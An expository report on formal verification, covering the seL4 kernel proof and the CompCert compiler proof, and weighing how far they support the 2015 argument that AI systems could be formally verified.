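# Verified software such as seL4 and CompCert as a model for verifying AI

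## What was claimed in 2015, and what a software proof is

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking each step, that a computer system meets a stated requirement. People have tried to apply it to operating systems since the 1970s. Between 2003 and 2015, several groups succeeded with software of practical size: seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system; CompCert, a compiler, which translates programs written in C into machine instructions; and flight-control software for airliners. In 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark cited such work as a reason to think that people could verify AI systems too. The strength of this argument depends on what a software proof establishes, and on what had to be true of these programs before anyone could produce one.

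In *Correct OS kernel?*, an article on the seL4 proof he led, Gerwin Klein writes that programs are "just mathematics in the end". A program's text determines what the computer will do for each possible input, provided that the computer works as documented. A claim about all of a program's runs is therefore a mathematical claim, which someone can try to prove. A tester instead runs the program on some inputs, looks at the results and extrapolates to the inputs she did not try.

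### A worked example

The following C function returns the absolute value of a whole number, that is, the number without its minus sign.

```
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the absolute value of an integer is never negative, but for the integers inside a computer this is false in exactly one case. A 32-bit integer has 2³² possible values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Half of them are negative and the other half includes zero, so the most negative value has no positive counterpart. In Java, a program that negates this value gets the same number back. The machine flips all 32 binary digits and adds one, which turns a 1 followed by 31 zeros into a 0 followed by 31 ones and then back into a 1 followed by 31 zeros. *Add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a safer function in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, calls this "surprising,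 but true". The C language standard leaves the result undefined.

Testing can easily miss this fault. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a warning from an automatic checker for Java code, describes it as a rare edge case for programmers who take the absolute value of a random integer. Only one input in 4,294,967,296 triggers it, so a million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of finding it. An experienced tester would try the extreme values by hand, and a fast machine could test all four billion inputs. But a function of two such integers has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second, and most programs have far more possible states than that. The problem is worse for machines that act on their own in the world. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies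 the risks of advanced AI, quotes a 2012 paper on Air Force autonomy as saying that it is becoming impossible to test all the states and input ranges of such systems.

A proof tool handles the example in another way. CppVerify, a small verifier for C++ code, takes the function together with the claim that its result is at least zero. As the tutorial CppVerify's *Your first verified function* explains, the tool rejects the claim and reports −2,147,483,648 as a counterexample. It accepts the claim once the programmer adds the condition that x is at least −2,147,483,647. The argument then needs two cases:

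- If x ≥ 0, the function returns x, which is not negative.
- If x < 0, then x lies between −2,147,483,647 and −1, so −x lies between 1 and 2,147,483,647. Every number in that range fits into 32 bits, so the machine's negation agrees with the arithmetical one and the result is positive.

These few lines cover 4,294,967,295 inputs, and they would be no longer if the integers had 64 bits.

The theorem has the form "if φ, then ψ". The condition on x is the environmental assumption φ, which must hold outside the function, and the claim about the result is the requirement ψ. Training slides by MERCE, Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre, compare the pair to a business contract, in which one side owes the result only if the other has met its terms. Adding φ made callers responsible for avoiding the excluded value but did not repair the function, so a proof of the larger program must show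 that no caller ever passes that value. OpenJDK instead changed the code, so that the new function stops with an error on that input. For that version, ψ is "returns a non-negative number or raises an error", and φ allows every 32-bit integer.

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do. For a function that computes absolute values, "the result is never negative" is a poor specification, because a function that always returned zero would satisfy it. *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013), a tutorial on a platform for analysing C code, sets the same exercise with a fuller requirement, that the result equals x when x is non-negative and −x otherwise. Proving that a program meets its full specification for every permitted input establishes functional correctness. The tutorial also says that a specification should reflect the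 informal intention, and advises against changing it merely to make verification easier. The tool cannot enforce this advice and will accept either the weak requirement or the full one.

Proofs about programs that run indefinitely also require invariants, which are statements that are true of the program's state before and after every operation. Suppose a program reads a stream of integers, all of which satisfy φ, and stores in a variable m the largest absolute value so far, starting from m = 0. The statement m ≥ 0 holds at the start. If it holds before a new integer arrives, it holds afterwards, because the program either leaves m unchanged or replaces it with a larger value. By induction, it holds after any number of steps, so it is an invariant. A proof about a kernel depends on a great many invariants.

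A tool can prove the absolute-value function correct automatically, but people wrote the proofs for seL4 and CompCert themselves. They used proof assistants, which are programs that check each step mechanically. The proof assistant was Isabelle/HOL for seL4 and Rocq (formerly Coq) for CompCert. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports an attempt to automate part of this work on seL4. It divides the work into writing the specification and constructing the proof, and describes both as immensely laborious.

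A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving. In the example, that includes the processor's circuits, the compiler, the rules by which the tool interprets the language, and the tool itself. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, points out that operating systems and similar software sit directly on the hardware and rely on its behaviour throughout. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, Klein said that even a perfectly verified system may still fail because a part overheats or someone drops it into a volcano.

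### The two claims

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* came out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. The first version is dated 23 January 2015, and the published version, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, appeared in *AI Magazine* later that year. An open letter supporting its priorities collected more than 8,000 signatures. The paper divides the problem of making AI robust into verification (whether the system satisfies its formal requirements), validity (whether a system that satisfies them can still behave badly), security against manipulation, and human control once the system is running.

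Russell and colleagues made two claims about verification that are easy to confuse. The first is that developers should be able to build AI systems on verified "substrates", meaning the operating system and other software underneath. The second is that people should be able to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, particularly designs made of components.

seL4 is direct evidence for the claim about substrates. A kernel does the same job whatever program runs on it, and nobody needs to understand that program to prove the kernel correct. Russell and colleagues expected verified low-level software to remove large classes of bugs, including vulnerabilities like Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used encryption software. They added that such work cannot remove every security flaw, because verification is only as strong as its assumptions. Even a perfect kernel would not stop an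 AI system running on it from making bad decisions.

The claim about designs depends on composition. Suppose one component provably produces numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and passes them to the absolute-value function. If that range satisfies the assumption in the function's proof, the two theorems can be combined into one about the pair without redoing either proof. Russell and colleagues had in mind agents with separate modules for predicting the world, estimating its present state, scoring outcomes, choosing actions and learning.

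Klein described to Muehlhauser how a well-chosen structure can shrink a proof. A device might keep a log that no other component is allowed to overwrite. If the system doesn't isolate its components, protecting the log requires a proof that every component that can write files behaves well, or else a proof that a complex file system is correct. A designer can instead put a small filter in front of the file system to refuse requests to write to the log. The filter is easy to prove correct, but the argument also needs an operating system that keeps the components apart, and a verified kernel can provide that separation.

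This second claim had less support. Russell and colleagues could cite similar results about control systems and some early work on neural networks, but no verified agent of the kind they described. They conceded that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare possible designs. Even with a proof about a design, the code may not implement that design, and a correct implementation of a learning algorithm may still learn the wrong behaviour. The second problem does not arise for a program such as the absolute-value function, because its code specifies its behaviour directly.

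### The caveats of 2015

Russell and colleagues stated most of the difficulties themselves. They considered the most salient difference to be that people define the correctness of ordinary software against a "fixed and known machine model", whereas an AI system, especially a robot, operates in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. They mentioned the option of proving that the system acts correctly given what it knows, and leaving the real environment out of the theorem. This makes a proof feasible, but the theorem no longer covers the case in which the system's information is wrong.

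When designers don't know enough in advance, they also have a reason to let the system learn, but learning makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that a learned rule is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, a learner picks from N possible rules one that fits all its training examples, and the guarantee holds once the number of examples reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2³²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ rules, so ln N is about 22 million. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a thousand then requires roughly 22 billion examples. Russell and colleagues called the sample sizes prohibitive and the theory's settings somewhat unrealistic, since it mostly assumes that training cases and later cases come independently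 from the same source.

The absolute-value function shows another weakness of statistical standards. The faulty version gives the wrong answer on about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of random inputs, so it would pass any such standard that is practical to apply, but an attacker who chose the input could make it fail every time.

The caveat about specifications concerns the theorem itself. Russell and colleagues gave its general form for an agent as "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". They observed that a verified agent can still disappoint, because φ may be false in the real world or because the agent may satisfy ψ and still do something nobody wanted. Their example of the second problem, from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it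 up again, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

No proof can close this gap in general, because proving that ψ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", and none exists. The constant-zero function is a small example of the same problem, except that everyone agrees on what an absolute value is and can see at once that the requirement falls short.

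For the longer term, Russell and colleagues considered systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of a similar system without becoming inconsistent. They left open whether anyone could get around this. They also warned that formal methods are hard to apply to physical systems that were not designed to be verified. Klein had told Muehlhauser much the same about software, saying that such code can be verified but that it takes far more work.

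*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, repeats the verification passage but makes a substantial concession that the shorter paper lacks. It treats the usefulness of proof for AI as an open question of cost and timing. Software engineering methods and standards, without any formal verification, might turn out to be the best route to confidence in large AI systems, or proof might be best in the long run but too expensive for the leading teams when they need it. For thecases where proof is too expensive, the survey proposes more modest work, such as programming languages that raise an error when a number overflows, and better quality control of popular machine-learning libraries. The hazardous bugs it lists include those that do not show up in ordinary testing, such as integer overflow, the fault in the absolute-value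 function.

### Which milestones the argument used

The 2015 passage on verification cites two achievements: seL4 and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for building high-assurance software. The January draft and the companion survey cite the same two in the corresponding passages. None of these passages mentions CompCert or flight-control software.

MIRI's introduction, from around the same year, recommends extending the stock of verified compilers and names the Verified Software Toolchain, a related project, but not CompCert. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz did mention aviation in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a viewpoint in the October 2015 *Communications of the ACM*. They praised the software in autopilots and spacecraft as "carefully tested and validated", which is a claim about engineering practice, not proof. They described guaranteeing the behaviour of machine-learned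 systems as a further technical challenge.

Programming-language researchers had grouped the milestones earlier. In *Mechanized semantics* (2010), Xavier Leroy, the main author of CompCert, listed it with seL4 as evidence that proof techniques scale to realistic systems. By 2018 the two had appeared in the AI policy literature, when a widely read report on malicious uses of AI cited them as very complex systems that had turned out to be amenable to formal proof. The report also records substantial scepticism about verifying AI at the workshop behind it, because of the complexity of some modern systems. According to the report, a complete proof for an AI system may be prohibitively expensive or even impossible, and parts such as the hardware are better candidates. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) lists CompCert and seL4 with the Airbus A340's primary flight-control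 software. These three examples test the 2015 argument better than its own two do, because a compiler and a flight controller have different surroundings from a kernel and different kinds of requirement.

### Three conditions

The proof about the absolute-value function needed fixed code, a precise specification and a bounded environment. The caveats from 2015 give reasons to doubt that any of these conditions holds for learned agents, which are systems that act in an environment and whose behaviour comes mainly from training.

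Fixed code matters because the theorem is about one particular program. Anyone who edits a line has to check the proof again, and an agent that keeps learning edits itself. Rechecking need not be slow. Diana Spears, who studied agents that adapt their plans, told MIRI that rechecking only the part of a plan affected by learning had been up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan, though she said the plan was tiny compared with what agents would use in practice. A frozen network, whose numerical weights no longer change, counts as fixed code, but that does not make a proof about it easy to find.

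A slide in Norvig's (2016) conference talk, *Verification and Validation of AI Software*, describes computer science as doing the right thing efficiently when you can define what that means, and AI as doing it "when you don't know what to do". Klein told Muehlhauser that verification is hugely beneficial where people can capture both the requirements and the system precisely. Nobody can write a specification ψ for "drive considerately" as they can for an absolute value.

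The environment of the absolute-value function is a range of integers, and φ describes it completely. At the other extreme, Klein saw little sense in verifying a system whose surroundings behave so randomly that even the best design would be right only half the time, and he thought nobody could verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour. Between these extremes, the bound on the environment can be quite coarse. Klein said that a self-driving car has to detect that something is in its way and react better than a human driver would, but its designers do not have to know whether the thing is an animal, debris or a small child.

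## seL4: the proof of an operating-system kernel

In a proof written in Isabelle, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing step. Researchers removed the last "sorry" from the seL4 proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The researchers, most of them at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, had shown that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification allows. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel.

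### What the kernel does and what it leaves out

A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a readable form of machine instructions.

seL4 is this small because it is a microkernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the governing rule: the kernel should include nothing that an ordinary, unprivileged program could do instead. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers therefore run as separate programs. The kernel keeps these programs apart, decides what runs next, carries messages between them, and passes on interrupts, the signals by which devices ask for attention.

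The kernel also lets a program act on another program or on a piece of memory only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to one object with a set of access rights. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because the kernel keeps all of them in its own data structures.

seL4 leaves even decisions about memory to programs outside the kernel. It hands all free memory to the first program that runs. A program that wants a new thread (a sequence of instructions that the kernel schedules separately) must supply the memory for the kernel's record of it. Klein and colleagues therefore had to prove that the mechanism for allocating memory works, but not that anyone's policy for dividing it makes sense. This design leaves more work to the people who build systems on seL4. Heiser calls the kernel "the assembly language of OSes" because it offers applications none of the usual services. A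 usable system needs far more code than the kernel's 8,700 lines, and the theorem doesn't cover that additional code.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel inside Isabelle's logic. The most general is the abstract specification, which describes what each operation does but not how. It uses simple mathematical objects such as sets, lists and trees, but it is precise about what a program can observe, including the format of arguments and error reports. It mostly uses 32-bit integers instead of unlimited ones. Where several outcomes would be correct, it allows them all. For example, it lets the scheduler, which chooses the next thread, pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does no work.

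The executable specification describes how the kernel carries out its operations. Developers wrote it in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. Its scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread it finds. If no thread is runnable, it runs the idle thread. The developers could run the Haskell version on simulated hardware, with real programs on top, before they wrote the final kernel. A mistake in the translation from Haskell could not invalidate the theorem, because the theorem is about the translated definitions and the C code.

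The developers then rewrote the kernel in C by hand. Haskell programs need a large support system, including automatic memory management that is unsuitable for real-time use, and verifying that system would have been harder than verifying the kernel. In C, the scheduler's queues are pointers in memory. The translation of the C code into Isabelle does affect what the theorem means, so the team modelled C in great detail. The model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes and defines how integers and larger structures occupy those bytes. For each use of a pointer, a person or tool has to prove that the pointer is not null and that its address is permitted for data of that type.

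Refinement connects the three descriptions. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, a later paper on the kernel's security, define it as follows. Let exec(M, s, a) be the set of observable states that a system M can reach from an initial state s through a sequence of events a. Then a detailed system C refines an abstract system A if

exec(C, s, a) ⊆ exec(A, s, a) for every s and every a.

In other words, C never does anything that A does not allow. Klein and colleagues call the three systems M_A (abstract), M_E (executable) and M_C (the C code), and proved two theorems:

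- M_E refines M_A.
- M_C refines M_E.

Since a subset of a subset is a subset, M_C refines M_A. The C code therefore has no behaviour that the abstract specification rules out.

### Forward simulation

Refinement is a claim about runs of any length, and forward simulation reduces it to a claim about single steps. The prover first chooses a relation R that holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ when they represent the same situation. She then shows that whenever R holds between s and σ, and the detailed system can move from s to s′, the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If the two systems start in related states, then by induction the abstract system can match every run of the detailed system.

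Suppose that thread X has priority 200 and is waiting for a message, thread Y has priority 200 and is ready to run, and thread Z has priority 100 and is also ready. The abstract state records which threads are runnable, Y and Z. The executable specification also has queues, with X and then Y in the queue for priority 200, and Z in the queue for priority 100. R requires the two states to agree about the threads, and the abstract state contains nothing that corresponds to the queues. One scheduling step then goes like this:

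1. The search reaches priority 200 and finds X. Since X is not runnable, the scheduler removes it from the queue.
2. The search goes on to Y, which is runnable, and the scheduler switches to Y.
3. The abstract scheduler could have chosen Y, Z or the idle thread. The prover matches the detailed step with the choice of Y.
4. Y is now running in both systems. The removal of X from its queue changed nothing that the abstract state records, so R holds again.

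The proof covers every possible arrangement of threads and queues. It would fail if a queue could refer to a thread that no longer exists, because the detailed scheduler might then switch to meaningless data and the abstract scheduler would have no matching step. The proof therefore needs an invariant guaranteeing that queues refer only to existing threads.

The prover repeats the process between the executable specification and the C code, where R has to connect each queue with pointers in memory. Klein and colleagues print the C function that changes a thread's priority. If the thread is in a queue and runnable, the function moves it from the queue for its old priority to the queue for the new one, and updates the priority in the thread's own record only in its last line. Until that line runs, the priority in the record doesn't match the queue. The proof has to allow for this mismatch and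 show that the function always corrects it.

The scheduler also shows how little an abstract specification may require. A kernel that ran the idle thread forever would satisfy the abstract scheduler, just as a function that always returns zero satisfies "the result is never negative". The guarantee that seL4 respects priorities comes from the proof that the C code refines the executable specification, and is absent from the abstract specification.

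### The invariants

The team proved more than 150 invariants. In the refinement between the abstract and executable specifications, 80% of the effort went into invariants and only 20% into matching the steps. Klein and colleagues sort them into four kinds:

- Low-level memory invariants concern where things are. No object is at address 0, and no two kernel objects overlap.
- Typing invariants concern what references point to. If a capability is supposed to refer to a thread, the memory at that address really contains a thread's record.
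- Data-structure invariants concern shape. In a list whose elements point both forwards and backwards, each backward pointer leads to the right element, and certain chains of pointers never form a loop.
- Algorithmic invariants concern how seL4 in particular works. For example, if a capability exists to reply to a thread, that thread is waiting for a reply.

Most of the effort went into algorithmic invariants, because many of them justify shortcuts in the code. For instance, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects that were there. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which others, and checks whether the capability for the block has any descendants. This takes a single pointer comparison, which is much faster than searching all of memory.

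Klein and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument that the comparison is enough. An object is live if it contains references to other objects. One invariant is that every live object has a capability somewhere. Another is that any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. If the block's capability has no descendants, then no capabilities exist for objects inside the block, so none of those objects is live. A third invariant is that references are symmetrical. If x refers to y, y holds a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly. Any object that something else referred to would therefore be live, so nothing else refers to the objects in the block, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

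A tester could try this operation many times without learning why it works. It works because of the invariants, but every kernel operation must preserve each of them, including operations unrelated to deletion.

### A kernel designed for proof

The developers designed seL4 to keep such arguments manageable, an approach this report calls design for proof. They began by restricting the proof to a single processor. When several processors run kernel code at once, each can change data that another is using, which makes proofs much harder.

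Interrupts cause a similar problem even on one processor. Suppose the kernel performs steps A, X and B in order, and an interrupt may arrive at X. The prover then has to show that A leaves the data in a state from which every interrupt handler can run correctly, and that every handler leaves it in a state from which B can run correctly. Disabling interrupts throughout every kernel operation would remove this difficulty, but devices might then wait too long.

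seL4 keeps interrupts disabled for most of the time that the kernel is running. At a few chosen points it polls, meaning that it checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel abandons the current operation, returns to the boundary between kernel and user program, and deals with the interrupt there. Afterwards it starts the operation again, with all the initial checks, so the proof needs no special treatment of the point where the operation stopped. Almost every operation is short enough to need no such point. The exception is the destruction of objects, which can take arbitrarily long, and for which the kernel saves its progress in the last remaining capability to the object.

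Moving every device driver except the timer driver out of the kernel removed another large source of complexity. The kernel also keeps its data in a fixed region of memory that it maps into every address space, so its accesses to that data never cause a memory fault.

Other restrictions concern the C language:

- The kernel never takes the address of a local variable, a temporary variable belonging to one function. The proof tools can then assume that no write through a pointer will change such a variable. Klein and colleagues call this the most far-reaching restriction, because C programmers commonly pass such addresses to return large results.
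- It never calls a function through a pointer, so the text of the program shows which function each call will run.
- It contains no goto statements, and no switch statements in which one case runs on into the next.
- If an expression contains several function calls, the tools require a proof that the functions have no side effects, because C does not fix the order in which they run.

Earlier attempts to make kernels provable had made them slower. The developers of UCLA Secure Unix, a project of the late 1970s, reported that their simplifications made the kernel about ten times slower. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for sending a message in seL4, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code. The message code they timed was not yet part of the verified kernel in 2009, but they expected no difficulty in verifying it. Later proofs cover this "fast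 path" on several Arm configurations.

### What the proof found

Before the proof about the C code started, several student projects and an unfinished port to x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in seL4. Verification then uncovered another 144, and the team made 54 further changes to the code only to make the proof easier.

The figures show how many defects remained in code that people were already using. They do not compare proof with an equally expensive programme of testing, because the 16 defects were found through ordinary use and the work on x86. The remaining defects often had trivial causes, such as typing errors, misread specifications, or places that someone had forgotten to update. On the Arm hardware, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the code checked for that value, but one place checked for NULL. Many of these mistakes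 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

None of the 144 defects was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof about the executable specification had already exposed those. That proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs, mainly missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and assumptions that were too strong about what is true while the kernel runs. The rest made verification easier. The proof writers could ask the designers to change the kernel, and Klein and colleagues considered this essential to finishing in the time available.

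### What the proof assumed

Klein and colleagues wrote that the kernel can never crash or otherwise behave unexpectedly as long as their assumptions hold. In 2009 the trusted base, apart from Isabelle itself, consisted of:

- the compiler, GCC;
- the assembly code, which among other things saves and restores a program's registers when the processor enters or leaves the kernel;
- the boot code, about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its initial state;
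- the management of caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and of the translation lookaside buffer, which holds recently used translations of memory addresses;
- the hardware, which has to work as the model describes.

The team also argued informally that the kernel's own view of memory stays consistent while address translation is on. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that devices able to write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, since they could overwrite the kernel. It also says that a mistake in Isabelle's checking is much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about code and hardware.

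One of these assumptions failed in a way users could notice. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance with an outdated capability for memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault and the kernel crashed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, from 2026, reports the repair and states that verified 32-bit Arm kernels had the bug too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works correctly. For version 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations and fixed further problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

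The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own count, and by definition it excludes any failure traced to one of the proof's assumptions. The comparison with unverified versions of seL4 is more informative because they come from the same project and share much of the design. In November 2025, version 14.0.0 fixed a crash in an unverified x86 configuration. The crash had affected every version since 4.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

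### Proofs about security and machine code

Klein and colleagues accepted the cynical view that a proof of this kind only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but pointed out that the specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it rules out whole classes of bugs. The specification is also much easier to reason about, so researchers could prove that it has desirable properties and then use refinement to show that the code has them too. Murray and colleagues estimated that working this way cut the effort of their security proof to about a tenth.

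In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved that seL4 enforces integrity, which means roughly that the running thread's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state. A companion result is that no thread can gain new authority if the system's designers distribute capabilities suitably at the start.

Confidentiality is harder. The post *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (microkerneldude, 2021), on Heiser's blog, points out that preventing unauthorised programs from reading a secret is not enough to protect it. A program might infer the secret from something else it can observe, such as whether an operation succeeds. Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference, which means that what a program can observe does not depend on activity that the policy hides from it. They assumed that all programs running after the system's initial set-up are malicious, cooperate with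 each other, and know the kernel's code.

Refinement does not automatically preserve this property, as the scheduler shows. A specification that allows any runnable thread to go next also allows an implementation whose choice depends on another program's secret. The specification would permit each choice, but the sequence of choices would reveal the secret. Murray and colleagues used a version of noninterference that refinement does preserve. They also added a scheduler that divides programs into partitions and runs the partitions in a fixed order, each for a fixed time, so that the choice of partition reveals nothing.

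The proof required no fixes for information leaks in the kernel's code, but it identified features that partitions must not use with each other. Some were well known to experts, but others were less obvious, such as deleting a capability in a way that another partition can detect. The theorem also requires that programs poll devices instead of receiving interrupts and that no device writes directly to memory. It does not cover leaks through the timing of operations.

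The proof of binary correctness meant that the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Automatic tools compare the C code with the machine code GCC produces from it. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* describes how the tools convert both programs into a common language that represents their control flow. SMT solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, then prove the two equivalent, one short piece at a time. If GCC has introduced an error into the kernel, the comparison should fail. The method also establishes whether GCC's interpretation of C matches the one used in the proof.

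### What the proofs cover in 2026

Only particular versions of seL4 are verified. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the system on top of it verified. The status of the main configurations, given below, comes from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the project's more recent news.

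| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes; confidentiality since 2026 | Not listed |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, but not listed |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, with real-time extensions | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

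Even for 32-bit Arm, the full set of proofs is listed for one board, and other 32-bit configurations have only a proof of functional correctness. None of the verified configurations includes the boot code, the debugging interfaces or the hardware that translates addresses for devices. All of them use a single processor core, although most modern machines have several. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a proof for a multi-core arrangement, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel, for the third quarter of 2028.

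Extending a proof to a new processor can require new ideas. Barry (2026), of the verification company Proofcraft, described extending the security proofs for 64-bit Arm to cover virtual processors for guest operating systems and floating-point units, which calculate with fractions. The team had to develop new proof techniques because the contents of both may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches from one program to another.

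### One case as evidence

seL4 shows that people can prove a complete and usefully fast kernel correct, which many had thought infeasible. It does not show how often such attempts succeed. The UCLA project finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs. A contemporary project, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proofs about an implementation, and two projects of the 2000s that modelled much of C++ did not verify substantial parts of a kernel. Klein and colleagues had better tools than the pioneers of the 1970s, for whom even pointers were a serious obstacle. They also had a small program and permission to change it.

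In 2015, Russell and colleagues hoped to verify AI agents by combining proofs about separate components. The seL4 theorems instead combine across levels of detail, from C code to executable specification to abstract specification. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that microkernels typically lack modularity and strong internal abstractions, the two properties that make verification easier to scale. He expected verification to scale better for application programs. The kernel proof by itself is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can be verified by combining proofs about their components.

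Klein also thought that proving functional correctness was not yet feasible for systems of millions of lines, and proposed confining the large parts instead. His example was a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. Its routers run on Linux, with around a million lines of code each, and he assumed that they would attack the system in any way they could. Only a manager program of about 2,000 lines had to be trustworthy. When the user changes networks, the manager destroys the old router, wipes the storage it could have used and starts a new one with access to the other network. Klein had not yet completed the formal proof for this design. A completed proof would guarantee that the networks stay separate even if the routers are hostile, though a router could still fail to deliver data.

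## CompCert: the proof of an optimising compiler

The 2009 proof of seL4 was about C code, but processors run the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. A mistake in this translation, called miscompilation, can turn a correct source program into a faulty executable. Suppose someone has proved that an absolute-value function written in C never returns a negative number for permitted inputs. If the compiler omits the negation, the proof about the C code still holds, but the compiled function returns −5 when given −5.

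Such mistakes do occur. The CompCert project's introduction, *Context and motivations*, cites a 1995 report of integer division defects in twelve of twenty commercial compilers. It also cites a 2008 study in which all thirteen C compilers tested generated wrong code for volatile variables, which often stand for hardware devices. In everyday software, compiler bugs matter far less than bugs in the source code, but makers of critical software have to guard against miscompilation with extra tests and reviews of the generated code. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) report in *CompCert* that makers of the most critical aircraft software often switched off optimisation altogether. Optimisation rewrites a program to make it faster or smaller, which gives a compiler more chances to introduce errors.

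The seL4 researchers dealt with this problem for one program by comparing GCC's output with the kernel's C code. CompCert's developers proved a theorem about the compiler itself that covers every program it compiles. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines a verified compiler as one with a machine-checked proof that the generated code behaves exactly as the semantics of the source program prescribes. The semantics of a language is a mathematical definition of what its programs do. The first public version of CompCert appeared in March 2008 and generated code for PowerPC processors, which were popular in avionics.

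### Semantic preservation

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour, which has two parts:

- whether the program ends normally, stops on an error or runs forever;
- its trace, the sequence of all its input and output operations, including every read and write of a volatile variable.

Ordinary arithmetic, ordinary memory accesses, running time and memory use do not count as observable behaviour. The theorem would therefore still hold if the compiled program were too slow for its job.

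Let Beh(P) be the set of observable behaviours that the semantics allows for a program P. For source programs that never run into an error such as division by zero, semantic preservation says:

If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

This is the refinement relation of the seL4 proof, applied to every pair of programs that the compiler can produce. Beh(C) can be smaller than Beh(S) because the C language leaves some choices open. Leroy and colleagues describe a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". The language doesn't fix the order of the two calls, so the program may print either "fg" or "gf". CompCert chooses to call g first, so the compiled program always prints "gf".

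The C standard leaves the effects of certain mistakes undefined, and the theorem doesn't require the compiler to preserve them. Suppose a program has an array t with two elements, t[0] and t[1], and writes to t[2]. The code CompCert generates doesn't check array bounds, so the write may land in unused space or overwrite the address where the processor should continue when the function ends. If nothing reads the array afterwards, the optimiser may also delete the write, and the program then ends normally. The theorem allows all these outcomes because it lets the compiled program replace undefined behaviour with something more definite.

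In the "if φ, then ψ" form, φ thus includes the condition that the source program has no undefined behaviour. Programmers have to establish this by other means, such as static analysis, which automatically computes facts that hold on every run. What counts as undefined also depends on how CompCert defines C. Unlike the C standard, CompCert's semantics gives overflow in signed arithmetic a definite result. A compiled absolute-value function therefore still returns a negative number for the most negative integer, because semantic preservation keeps all of the source program's defined behaviour, including the programmer's bugs.

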